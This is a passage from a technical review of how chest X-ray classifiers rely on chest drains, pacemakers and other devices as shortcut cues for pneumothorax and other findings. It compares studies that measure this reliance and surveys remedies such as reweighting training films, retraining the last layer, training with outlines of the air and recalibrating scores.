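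4. Let the network redraw the remaining area without a prompt, so that the edit blends in.

The keep mask is necessary because the diffusion model has itself learned that drains and pneumothorax occur together. The team tried an earlier editing method without masks, and it erased the drain along with the pneumothorax.

The team then trained a pneumothorax classifier on CANDID-PTX, a collection in which only 1% of films show a drain without a pneumothorax. It classified 93.3% of the ordinary test films correctly, but only 17.9% of the 628 edited films. It reported a pneumothorax on the other 82%, although the edits had removed the air. The ordinary test set contained only 16 films with a drain and no pneumothorax, so this failure barely affected the overall accuracy.

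The edits may have left traces, such as remaining air or an unnatural texture, that could explain the result. To check this, the team tested a second classifier, trained on SIIM-ACR to outline pneumothoraces and drains as well as detect pneumothorax. It did as well as the first on the ordinary films (93.7%) and classified 81.7% of the edited ones correctly. If the edits had left a lot of visible air, this classifier should have raised far more false alarms. The check isn't conclusive, because two classifiers with different training may react differently to the same trace, and Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that a fall in accuracy can reflect poor edits. But traces alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

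A more important limitation is that the experiment changed only the air and left the drain in place. It shows that the first classifier could predict a pneumothorax without visible air. The drain is the most obvious remaining cue, but any other tubes and signs of surgery were still there too.

### Adding and removing drains

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, edited the drain instead. Their method partly obscures a film with noise, then removes the noise while a separate drain classifier steers the image towards "drain" or "no drain". A penalty keeps the result close to the original. From halfway through, the method also keeps changes only in the areas that differ most from the original. They trained the drain classifier only on films showing disease, to reduce the risk that an edit would change the disease as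 well.

The team also built three training sets from ChestX-ray14, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the pneumothorax films had a drain, and trained the same kind of network on each. At 50%, the drain gave no information about the label. All three networks then scored the same balanced test films before and after editing.

| Pneumothorax films with a drain in training | AUROC, test films with the same mix | AUROC, balanced test films | Average rise in score after adding a drain | Average fall in score after removing a drain |
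|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

Adding a drain raised the score more when drains and pneumothorax were more closely linked in the training set. This is good evidence that the networks used the drain. It also answers much of the objection about editing traces, because the same edits hardly affected the network trained on balanced films. A trace could explain the larger effects in the other two networks only if biased training had made them sensitive to it, which is most likely if the trace looked like a drain.

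Removing a drain had surprisingly little effect, even on the network trained on films in which every pneumothorax came with a drain. The removals were probably incomplete. When Weng and colleagues removed drains from 164 films, the drain classifier's confidence changed by only 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing pacemakers from CheXpert films changed the pacemaker classifier's confidence by an average of 0.76. The pacemaker removals also had a much larger effect on a network trained to detect an enlarged heart from films in which every enlarged heart came with a pacemaker, lowering its average score by 0.40.

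The AUROCs show that an ordinary test can mislead. On films with the same mix as its training set, the 75% network scored 0.87, compared with 0.70 for the balanced network. On balanced films, the two scored about the same. The drain had improved the 75% network's test result without making it any better at finding pneumothorax across the four combinations of drain and disease.

The drain labels are a weakness of this experiment. For films with a pneumothorax, the team could use the non-expert labels from Cheplygina and colleagues, but for healthy films it relied on a detector trained on those labels. The team kept only films that the detector scored above 0.8 or below 0.01. Any remaining label errors would have made the link between drains and pneumothorax weaker than intended.

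### Training size and how easy the drain is to learn

Larger training sets only slightly narrowed the gap in AUROC between drained and undrained cases, although more films might have helped a network learn to recognise the edge of the lung and rely less on the drain. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained networks on between 4,000 and 24,000 CheXpert films, half of which showed a pneumothorax. They tested each network on 300 pneumothorax films with drains and 300 without, using controls that had neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. With the smallest training set, the AUROC was 0.80 on drained cases and 0.70 on undrained ones. With the largest, it was 0.85 and 0.77. On ChestX-ray14 films, the gap narrowed from 0.17 to 0.16.

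A shortage of training films therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, at least within this range. But the experiment can't identify the cause, because it changed the mix of drains only in the test films.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* argues that a misleading cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the real signs. The researchers first tested this with pairs of small pictures, one above the other. The network had to tell coats from dresses in the lower picture, but during training the upper picture also predicted the answer perfectly. When the upper picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier to recognise than the clothes, the network relied on it, and blanking out the digit reduced accuracy to 51%. When the upper picture was an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to recognise than the clothes, blanking it out left accuracy at 99%, so the network had not relied on it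 despite the perfect correlation.

To find out whether drains are easy in this sense, the researchers measured each film's "prediction depth". At each layer of the network, they predicted the film's label from the labels of the 29 training films whose internal representations were closest to its own. The prediction depth is the layer after which this prediction stops changing.

One study compared two versions of ChestX-ray14 that had the same healthy patients. Every pneumothorax case had a drain in one version, and none did in the other. In a 121-layer network, predictions settled at layer 53 on average with drains and layer 75 without. When the network was trained on the ordinary ChestX-ray14, predictions for a group of films settled as early as layer 4, and this was already visible after one pass through the training data. These results fit the idea that drains are an easy cue, but the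 two versions contained different pneumothorax films, so the drained cases may have been easier for another reason.

Pedersen and colleagues found a different pattern in MedCLIP. They attached a small classifier to each of the 16 blocks of its image network and trained them on ordinary ChestX-ray14 films. Confidence was low and similar for films with and without drains until block 13, where it began to differ between the two groups. They interpret this as a sign of a shortcut, because an earlier study had found that small artificial marks, such as a red square, affect the later layers.

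The two studies used different networks and measured different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But if an effect in either an early or a late layer can count as evidence of a drain shortcut, the layer alone is weak evidence of what the network is using. MedCLIP also mainly separated films with a pneumothorax from films without one, as expected of a network that detects the disease. The confidence measure records only how far a prediction is from 0.5, not whether the prediction is for or against a pneumothorax.

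### What heat maps can add

*Beyond Distribution Shift* used heat maps to see what the early layers responded to. A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. Some highlighted drains, and others highlighted irrelevant marks. Heat maps can help identify a possible shortcut, especially if nobody has thought of drains yet, but they don't show how much the score would change if the drain were gone.

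Heat maps can also point to the wrong place. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks of different designs on ChestX-ray14 and tested their heat maps on 520 findings in CheXpert films. The brightest point fell inside the area radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with the other. Radiologists who marked the same findings with a single point placed it inside the outlined area for 88.8%.

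Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heat maps could reveal individual errors. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence. The addition raised the detector's AUROC by no more than 0.011 at any of the three test sites. The study wasn't about drains, and its measure would be a poor way to detect reliance on them, because a drain lies largely inside the chest and a map focused on one would still score well.

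### Sorting a model's internal features

In November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire examined a model's internal features to try to find out what it responds to, which is more useful to know than where it responds. For *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, they built an extreme training set of 1,152 CheXpert films, half showing both a pneumothorax and a drain and half showing neither. They ran the films through RAD-DINO, one of the foundation models that Li and colleagues had tested, and trained a single layer on top to detect pneumothorax.

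The test set had 100 films, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. Accuracy in the worst of these four groups was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% when the same layer was trained on balanced films, a difference of about six films in a group of 25. The balanced result is still close to chance, so the drain can't be the only reason for the poor performance.

RAD-DINO represents an image as long lists of numbers that are hard for people to interpret. A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that learns to rebuild each list by combining a few items from a large dictionary. In this study the dictionary had 12,288 items, called features, and the autoencoder could use only 64 at a time. This restriction makes each feature more likely to stand for one recognisable thing, which a person can try to identify by looking at the parts of the images where the feature is most active.

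Fel and colleagues selected the 120 features that best separated the two halves of the training set. They gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, no drain labels and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how clearly each feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. Twenty-four features scored at least 8. When the team asked more generally about cues that aren't evidence of pneumothorax, 38 scored that high, including features for ECG leads, text printed on the film and the edges of the image.

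The team chose the two halves to differ in drains, so it isn't surprising that drain features separated them. Finding a feature in RAD-DINO also doesn't prove that the layer on top uses it. An intervention provides better evidence. The team penalised the layer for depending on the internal difference between films with and without drains, calculated from groups with equal numbers of pneumothorax cases. Although the penalty is mainly a method of repair, it closed most of the gap to balanced training. The layer must therefore have depended on the drain, or on something that usually accompanies it even among patients with the same diagnosis.

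Choosing training films by whether they show a drain also selects for whatever else is common among patients with drains, such as ECG leads and printed text on the film. A model trained on these films can therefore fail on the misaligned films partly because of these other cues.

### From constructed datasets to hospital archives

When every pneumothorax in the training data has a drain and no other film does, a network can make perfect predictions from the drain alone, and nothing in training requires it to learn the edge of the lung. Real archives contain many exceptions, so a network that relies only on the drain makes errors during training. Results from perfectly correlated data therefore show that a network can use the drain, but they probably exaggerate how much it relies on the drain after ordinary training.

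The 75% training sets look closer to reality and may even understate the problem. Kina and Petersen put drains in 75% of the pneumothorax films and 25% of the others, so the odds of a drain were nine times as high in the pneumothorax films. In the Munich test set, the odds were about 20 times as high, and the SIIM-ACR figures give a similar ratio. By this measure, drains predict pneumothorax better in these two collections than in the 75% sets, though not perfectly.

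Kina and Petersen's network relied heavily on drains even with the 75% mix, but the team had excluded films with uncertain drain labels, which made the cue cleaner than it would be in an archive. Constructed training sets are also much smaller. Weng and colleagues made three with 2,771 films each, compared with more than 100,000 in all of ChestX-ray14. A larger collection gives a network more chances to learn the fainter signs in the lung, although the results from Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that networks improve only slowly as films are added.

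The first classifier in *RadEdit* is more informative about ordinary training, because it was trained on a hospital collection in which nobody had arranged the mix of drains and pneumothorax. Its results and the Munich comparison, in which CheXNet could hardly distinguish untreated pneumothoraces from controls with drains, are strong evidence that models trained on such collections rely on drains. The size of the effect is less certain. Measuring how much of the original audit's gap of 0.17 comes from the drain would require removing the drains from the same films, leaving the air untouched, and running the same network again.

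## Training and recalibration methods that reduce the gap

Ordinary training lowers the average error over all films, and a model can do this partly by using the chest drain as a cue. Remedies include reweighting the films, retraining only part of the network, training the network with the location of the air, and correcting its scores afterwards. A remedy may make the model better at telling an undrained pneumothorax from a healthy film without a drain, or it may only raise the scores of undrained films relative to drained ones.

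### Giving rare combinations more weight

The simplest remedy is to weight each training film by the inverse of its group's size, with one group for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. If the imaginary set of 1,100 films were a training set, each of its 20 undrained pneumothoraces would count four times as much as a drained one, and about 48 times as much as a healthy film without a drain. All four groups would then have the same total weight, so the drain would no longer help to predict the label. But the network would still train on only 20 different undrained pneumothoraces.

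Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, tried this on CheXpert, treating any medical device, not only drains, as the misleading cue. They labelled a few films for devices by hand, then gave each remaining training film the label of the examples it most resembled. They then trained a simple classifier on features from a frozen medical image network. In each class, about 98% of the training films belonged to just one of the two device groups, while the test films were balanced.

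| Method | Accuracy in the worst group | Average accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.6% | 63.9% | 0.690 |
| Inverse-size weights | 71.0% | 80.0% | 0.888 |
| JTT | 57.3% | 71.1% | 0.787 |
| DFR | 58.6% | 69.3% | 0.755 |
| SpurCon | 73.0% | 80.7% | 0.889 |

SpurCon, the team's own method, trains the network to produce similar features for X-rays that share a diagnosis but differ in devices, with the most emphasis on pairs from the same patient. It gained only two points over simple weighting, which SpurCon's final classifier also used. The results for JTT and DFR, both explained below, come from a different network pretrained on everyday photographs, so the table doesn't show that they are worse than weighting.

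Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) focuses training on whichever group has the highest average error. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this fails when applied naively to large networks. Such a network can fit its training data perfectly, which leaves almost no training error in any group for the method to reduce, and the failure appears only on new images. Stopping training early, or penalising large weights more than usual, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

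*Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) reports that group DRO also improved performance on a minority subgroup when the misleading cue was a medical device. The team generated altered images to see what would change each classifier's decision. The alterations appeared around the device for the ordinary classifier but left it almost untouched for the classifier trained with group DRO.

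Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, and the large X-ray collections don't have drain labels. For this reason, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues could not run group DRO on ChestX-ray14 in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022).

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model without drain labels. A first model identifies the training images it gets wrong, and a second model trains with extra weight on those images (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*). If the first model relies on drains, its errors should include many undrained pneumothoraces. They will also include films with wrong labels, which seem to be common among undrained positives, so the second model may learn from the labelling mistakes. Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) tested JTT on SIIM-ACR in *Reducing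 Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*. It raised the misaligned AUROC from 0.46 to 0.56, still close to chance.

### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that an ordinary network has learned the real signs of disease as well as the shortcut, but combines them badly. Developers retrain only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score. They use a small set of X-rays with equal numbers of all four combinations of pneumothorax and drain, each present or absent. Only this set needs drain labels.

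The assumption holds up well on photographs. Izmailov and colleagues used a standard set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Accuracy in the worst group was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After the team retrained the last layer of both networks, it was 91.1% for the ordinarily trained network and 90.0% for the group DRO network. Group DRO had therefore improved the weighting of the features much more than the features themselves.

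The team also included ChestX-ray14, but measured performance there by the lower of the two shared-negative AUROCs. That figure can be low simply because undrained pneumothoraces are fainter, as in the example of the imaginary "lung only" model, so it is weak evidence of whether a method has removed a shortcut.

DFR has had mixed results on medical images. Le and colleagues tested it on pictures of skin lesions, where nearly half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch on the skin nearby and none of the cancers did. Retraining raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on harmless lesions without a patch from 94% to 78%. Some of the features that DFR kept responded to the patch if there was one and to the lesion if there wasn't, so reweighting them can't separate the two. For drains, Kina and Petersen found that DFR raised the misaligned AUROC of their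 CheXpert network from 0.23 to 0.45, which is still slightly worse than chance.

Developers can penalise the last layer for using the drain instead of retraining on balanced films, as Fel and colleagues did with RAD-DINO. In one version, they replaced the drain labels with a language model's ratings of RAD-DINO's internal features, and penalised several directions in the feature space instead of one. Several variants matched or beat the 56.0% worst-group accuracy of balanced training. This version still depended on drain labels, because the team balanced the films used to find the directions by drain status and tuned the settings on a validation set with drain labels. Each group had 25 test films, so small improvements on 56.0% mean little.

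### Showing the network where the air is

An outline of the air marks where the pneumothorax is on a film, while a label for the whole film gives no location. Most of a drain lies outside the outline, so the network learns to treat those pixels as negative. Saab and colleagues call this added detail spatial specificity. They compared whole-film labels, boxes drawn around the air, and exact outlines, training on about 10,000 SIIM-ACR films and testing on 1,000.

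| Training labels | Overall AUROC | Misaligned AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole film | 0.909 | 0.455 |
| Whole film, with JTT | 0.926 | 0.559 |
| Boxes | 0.924 | 0.720 |
| Outlines | 0.933 | 0.820 |

These networks have nearly the same overall AUROC, although the first ranked undrained pneumothoraces slightly below healthy films with a drain and the last usually ranked them above. GEORGE, a method that first searches for hidden groups, reached a misaligned AUROC of 0.634. Outlines improved performance on misaligned films without lowering the overall AUROC.

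The box and outline networks shared a design and training routine, but the whole-film network differed in both. The rise from 0.72 with boxes to 0.82 with outlines is therefore better evidence that spatial detail helps than the larger rise from 0.46 to 0.72. The study doesn't report a separate AUROC for distinguishing undrained pneumothoraces from undrained healthy films, so it is unclear how much outlines would help in a clinic where no patients have drains. Results from the Munich networks, which were also trained on outlines, suggest that they could help there.

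Even with outlines, AUROC on misaligned cases stayed 0.11 below the overall AUROC. Saab and colleagues point out that the tip of a drain can lie inside the air pocket, and that a drain's position is a clue to where the air is. They also suggest that treated pneumothoraces may be more extreme and so easier to outline.

The main cost is the annotators' time. Saab and colleagues estimate that boxes for 10,000 positive films would cost about $280 more than whole-film labels, and outlines about $12,200 more. These estimates assume one second per click, 45 clicks per outline and a clinician paid $100 an hour, and exclude the time needed to find the pneumothorax. Even a small number of outlines helps. With 600 training films, half of them positive, the misaligned AUROC was 0.66, and two techniques for making better use of limited outlines raised it to between 0.68 and 0.70. Annotators don't have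 to label drains, but they can only outline air they can see, so the faintest cases benefit least.

### Moving scores to a common disease rate

Kina and Petersen argued in September 2026 that developers can correct much of the problem without retraining the network. Their argument starts from calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 75% of films with a score of 0.75 show a pneumothorax. Ordinary training tends to calibrate the network separately for films with and without drains, if the network can distinguish them. When pneumothorax is much more common among films with drains, the network therefore learns to start from a higher probability of pneumothorax for those films.

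Drains appear in 75% of the pneumothorax films and 25% of the others. If the two classes are equally large, 75% of films with a drain and 25% of films without one are pneumothorax cases. A film whose lungs show no evidence for or against pneumothorax would therefore score 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without.

The remedy is to recompute each score as if both groups had the same disease rate. Write *r* for the original score, *p* for the rate in the film's own group and *q* for the common rate. Then

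new score = (*q*/*p*) × *r* / [(*q*/*p*) × *r* + ((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) × (1 − *r*)]

With a common rate of 50%, the drained film has *r* and *p* both equal to 0.75, so the numerator is (0.5/0.75) × 0.75 = 0.5. The second term in the denominator is (0.5/0.25) × 0.25 = 0.5, and the new score is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. For the undrained film, *r* and *p* are both 0.25, and the same steps also give 0.5, so the drain no longer affects the score.

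With these rates, the formula divides the odds of pneumothorax by three for every drained film and multiplies them by three for every undrained film. A drained film with a score of 0.60 drops to 0.33, while an undrained one with a score of 0.40 rises to 0.67, so the undrained film now ranks higher. The choice of common rate doesn't affect the ranking, because changing it multiplies the odds for all films by the same amount.

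In practice, Kina and Petersen did not plug rates into the formula. They fitted a separate correction curve for each group on validation films, weighted so that positives and negatives counted equally. They tried this on a standard 121-layer network and on two frozen foundation models, with these results on CheXpert:

| Network and method | Aligned AUROC | Misaligned AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.995 | 0.226 |
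| Standard network, DFR | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| Standard network, CDAN | 0.691 | 0.675 |
| Standard network, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedSigLIP, recalibrated | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 | 0.642 |
| MedImageInsight, recalibrated | 0.730 | 0.893 |

CDAN is an older method that discourages a network from learning features that reveal the drain. Its results are nearly as good as those of recalibration, but it requires retraining the network.

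### What recalibration leaves unchanged

Kina and Petersen conclude that the standard network still contained the diagnostic signs, and that its classification layer was the main bottleneck. The first conclusion is convincing, because a network that had learned only to detect drains would score all films with drains alike and all films without drains alike. Correction curves could then raise its misaligned AUROC above 0.5 only by lowering its aligned AUROC below 0.5, but in this study both reached 0.73.

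The second half is less certain. Recalibration uses only the final score and the drain status, so the score already contained the information about the lungs, and the classification layer had merely raised it too much when a drain was present. The foundation models also reached higher misaligned AUROCs after the same correction, which suggests that feature quality still matters.

If each group's correction curve always rises, recalibration keeps the films within that group in the same order, so it can't change the within-group AUROCs. It affects only how drained films rank against undrained ones. For the imaginary "drain first" model, an ideal correction would lower the aligned AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 and raise the misaligned AUROC from 0 to 0.80, but the AUROC among undrained films would stay at 0.80. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain, recalibration would have the same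 effect as lowering the threshold, so the model would find more pneumothoraces and raise more false alarms. Recalibration would help untreated patients most in a queue that also contains films with drains, because it would move the untreated patients' films up.

Most of the earlier aligned AUROC of 0.995 came from recognising drains, so its fall to 0.73 isn't a loss of diagnostic skill. A developer might still reject the remedy, because on the imaginary test set, where three-quarters of the pairs are aligned, recalibrating "drain first" would lower its overall AUROC from 0.944 to 0.80. On Kina and Petersen's balanced test set, where all four comparisons count equally, the changes in the standard network raise the overall AUROC by about 0.06.

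The corrected scores are no longer accurate probabilities for the archive either. Kina and Petersen describe the original model as overconfident about drained films and underconfident about undrained ones, which is true on balanced films. On films with the same mix as the training set, those with a drain are more likely to show a pneumothorax, so the original scores would be closer to the true probabilities.

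A hospital would also need to know whether each new film shows a drain, because a mistake would move the score in the wrong direction. For example, if software mistook an ECG lead for a drain on an undrained film whose lungs give no clue, the rates above would lower the film's score from 0.25 to 0.10, when it should have risen to 0.50. This would push an untreated patient further down the queue. Kina and Petersen's other method avoids this problem because it needs drain labels only for training, not for new patients. It adds a penalty during training if the average score of pneumothorax films differs between those with and without drains, and does the same for healthy films.

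The CheXpert test set had only 100 films, so each AUROC in the table compares 25 positives with 25 negatives. For an AUROC of 0.73, the margin of error is about ±0.14. The spread across the ten runs of each experiment mainly reflects differences between trained networks, not the choice of test films. The rise from 0.23 to 0.73 is too large to be due to chance, but the differences between the better methods could be. Recalibration seems to have overshot in both foundation models, whose misaligned AUROCs ended up well above their aligned ones.

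### A model built by coding agents

Unlike recalibration, retraining can improve how a model ranks undrained films. The clearest example is a study by Zhao and colleagues, first posted in April 2026, in which a clinician asked an AI coding agent for a pneumothorax model that would not depend on drains. Most ChestX-ray14 films have no drain labels, so the agent proposed training a drain detector on NEATX, the non-expert labels from Cheplygina and colleagues. The clinician agreed, and on NEATX films that the agent had set aside, the detector found every drain and was right 97.1% of the time.

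The agent used the detector's output to combine several remedies. It balanced the training films across the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. It also used a second part of the network to predict from the internal features whether a drain was present, and adjusted those features to make the prediction fail. It blended pairs of films and softened the labels, two common ways to reduce overconfident predictions. The agent had up to 30 rounds to improve the model and never saw the test films.

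The partial correlation that the team used to measure reliance on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms on films with a drain fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no part. The AUROC on films without drains improved in all five test collections, compared with a model that the agent had built without the clinician's advice:

| Test films | Without the advice | With the advice |
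|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ACR | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| Nagoya, Japan | 0.701 | 0.898 |

These figures are the most relevant to undiagnosed patients because they compare only films labelled drain-free, where a drain should not affect the model's output. They don't show which remedy worked, since the agent changed several things at once, and some of the gain may have nothing to do with drains. The drain labels came from the detector, so some films in the "drain-free" groups may contain a drain.

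Among missed pneumothoraces, the share without a chest drain fell from 84% to 32%, but part of that fall could be because the model missed more of the drained ones. The final model misses a larger share of drained pneumothoraces than of undrained ones, so it would be a poor choice for checking whether air has returned in a treated patient.

The model would also raise many false alarms in screening. On films without drains, its sensitivity was 68% and its specificity 85%. If 10 of 1,000 such films showed a pneumothorax, the model would find about seven of them and wrongly flag about 150 of the others. The agent's user guidance says that the default threshold favours specificity because a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false alarm, but that is a reason to favour sensitivity.

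## Other devices and signs of treatment that models use as cues

Hospital X-rays show many devices besides chest drains. *PCXR-Copilot* (2026) marked the devices on 1,000 X-rays of children, all chosen to show at least one. Wires used to close the breastbone after surgery appeared on 732 films, tubes through the nose to the stomach on 578, ECG leads on 536, chest drains on 354 and pacemakers on 136. The films came from no more than 105 patients, so these counts aren't typical of hospital X-rays, but they show that devices often occur together. A model that ignored drains could still respond to breastbone wires or ECG leads on the same film.

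Devices can help a model predict a label for different reasons.

| What the device reveals | Examples | Labels it may help to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has treated the disease | Chest drain, wires and clips left by surgery | Pneumothorax, fluid around the lung, enlarged heart |
| The patient is very ill | Breathing tube, central venous line | Pneumonia, fluid in the lungs |
| Staff are monitoring the patient, or the patient has a related condition | ECG leads, pacemaker | COVID-19, heart failure, enlarged heart |

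Treatment predicts several labels besides pneumothorax. When Wang and colleagues used word counts in patients' earlier notes to predict labels, "thoracentesis" (drawing fluid from the chest with a needle) was the second most useful word for fluid around the lung, ahead of "effusion". For fluid inside the lungs, the most useful word was "lasix", a drug that makes the body shed fluid. Neither treatment leaves an object in the chest, so an image model has less to detect than with a drain.

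### Pacemakers and heart disease

Pacemakers are the best-documented cue after drains. A pacemaker treats a faulty heartbeat, but many patients with that problem also have an enlarged heart. Weng and colleagues repeated their drain experiment with pacemakers. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert films, then edited the images to add or remove pacemakers.

| Enlarged-heart films with a pacemaker in training | AUROC, test films with the same mix | AUROC, balanced test films | Average rise in score after adding a pacemaker | Average fall in score after removing one |
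|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

The 100% network scored almost perfectly on films like those in its training set but little better than chance on balanced ones. As with drains, the edits had the largest effect on the network whose training data linked the device most closely to the disease.

A change in one film's score after an edit is weak evidence of a shortcut. Editing moved scores by an average of 0.12 in the balanced network and 0.15 in the 75% network, regardless of direction. Most of the movement in the balanced network cancelled out across films, so it can't reflect a consistent preference for pacemakers. Only the average signed change over many films is informative.

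An earlier study, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020), used data from 1,296 patients at a Michigan hospital whose blood oxygen had fallen dangerously low. The researchers trained networks to diagnose heart failure on data in which it always occurred with another attribute, such as being female or having a pacemaker, and tested them on 111 patients in whom the two were unrelated. The AUROC fell to 0.66 when the attribute was sex, compared with 0.81 after training on data without the link, but did not fall when the attribute was having a pacemaker.

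This result doesn't show that pacemakers are harmless. Only 9% of the patients had one, or about 117 people across the training and test data, and Jabbour and colleagues point to the few positive cases and wide error bars. In a separate test, the network detected pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.97 after training on only about 75 patients who had one, though it was helped by earlier training on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, whose labels include one for devices.

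In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) examined networks trained on CheXpert to detect an enlarged heart. They found a direction in the networks' internal features that separated films with a pacemaker from films without one. Some of the films that scored highest in this direction showed a pacemaker but were not labelled as having one, so the method also found labelling errors. But a network can represent a pacemaker without using it to detect an enlarged heart, and when the team tested remedies on CheXpert, it used an artificial change in brightness instead of pacemakers. It is still unclear how much a network trained on the ordinary mix of CheXpert films relies on pacemakers.

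### Tubes, lines and the "support devices" label

There is less evidence on intensive-care devices. Rafferty and Rajan warn that breathing tubes, drains and ventilator equipment are often visible in MIMIC-CXR and may indirectly indicate how ill a patient is. This is plausible, but their experiments compared hospitals, ages and sexes, not films with and without devices.

In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to guide the editing of a film until the classifier no longer detected fluid around the lung. The edited film still showed the fluid, and they concluded that the classifier had associated the disease with the patient's device. They then built an editor that follows written instructions and added its images to a classifier's training data. Accuracy for fluid around the lung rose from 80% to 88%. This may not mean the classifier relied less on devices, because devices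 and fluid still tend to occur together in the test set of ordinary CheXpert films. The extra training images could have helped in other ways.

These devices are hard to study partly because CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR have only one label, "support devices", for everything from a pacemaker to a feeding tube. Kumar and colleagues count 108,085 CheXpert films with this label, nearly half the collection. Researchers who split a model's results by this label group together devices that predict different diseases.

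The label is also unreliable. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares several sources of labels for the same 735 MIMIC-CXR films. Two sources that labelled the images directly marked devices on 24% and 49% of them. Labels from the "findings" section of the radiologists' reports gave 32%, and those from the "impression", or conclusion, gave 18%. Radiologists may leave an unchanged device out of the impression, so devices are probably present on many films without the label. Such errors can hide a gap in performance, as errors in drain labels can.

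Models built early in the pandemic to detect COVID-19 seem to have used ECG leads as a misleading cue. *POTHER* (Szczepański, Sitek and colleagues, 2022) used methods that explain a model's decisions and found that the leads often influenced those decisions. A patient ill enough to need heart monitoring may be more likely to have severe COVID-19, but the leads don't distinguish it from other serious illnesses.

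### Models that produce text

Newer models that answer questions or write reports can use the same cues. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested which of about 20,000 words describe things that affect a model's answers. For each word, they found a direction in the model's internal features that tracked how well the word fitted an image, then calculated how much a small step in that direction would change the answer. On artificial images with a known misleading cue, the method identified the direction of the cue's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations between images and answers.

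When Janizek and colleagues analysed a model that sorts CheXpert films into normal and abnormal, "wiring" was among the most influential concepts. They regard this as a shortcut. That depends on what "abnormal" means, since a patient with pacemaker wires has a heart problem even if the lungs are clear.

Report-writing models can also make the opposite inference, from the type of patient to the device. *AR-RRG* (2026) describes a system that retrieves similar past cases to help it write a report. On an intensive-care film with a breathing tube, a stomach tube and a line in a neck vein, versions without retrieval missed the devices. The full system included them, inferring their presence from similar cases. The paper presents this as an improvement, but retrieval could also add a breathing tube to the report of a patient who has none but resembles patients who do.

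*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) presents three example cases. In one, the general-purpose model Qwen3.5 reported a tracheostomy tube (a breathing tube through the neck) that was absent from the reference report. In another, it wrongly reported that a central line had been removed, and it interpreted a long-standing shadow as worsening pneumonia. The researchers selected these cases, so they don't show how common such errors are. They also don't show whether the mistake about the line caused the mistake about the shadow.

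### Why devices are easy to learn

Metal absorbs far more X-rays than soft tissue does, so it appears bright, with sharp edges, and it looks much the same from one patient to the next. Pacemakers are distinctive enough that Howard, Fisher and colleagues (2019), in *Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks*, built a network to identify the manufacturer and model group from an X-ray, using images of 1,676 devices. Plastic tubes are fainter, but many have a radiopaque line like a chest drain's.

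These features remain visible when developers shrink the films. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels. In a 224-pixel image, each pixel covers nearly 2 millimetres, so a lung edge half a millimetre wide fills just over a quarter of a pixel and keeps only that share of its already low contrast. A steel wire one millimetre wide keeps more than half of a much higher contrast. A pacemaker's casing is several centimetres across and loses almost no contrast.

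Crosby, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Network output visualization to uncover limitations of deep learning detection of pneumothorax*, argue that the signs of a pneumothorax are typically invisible at 224 or 256 pixels, the image sizes used in several studies that reported high performance. They trained a network using 5,346 films whose labels two radiologists had confirmed, and it reached an AUROC of 0.78. In 67% of the pneumothoraces it detected, the most influential areas of the heat map didn't overlap with the pneumothorax. Heat maps can be wrong, and these don't show that the network was using drains, but they are consistent with it often relying on something other than the pneumothorax itself.

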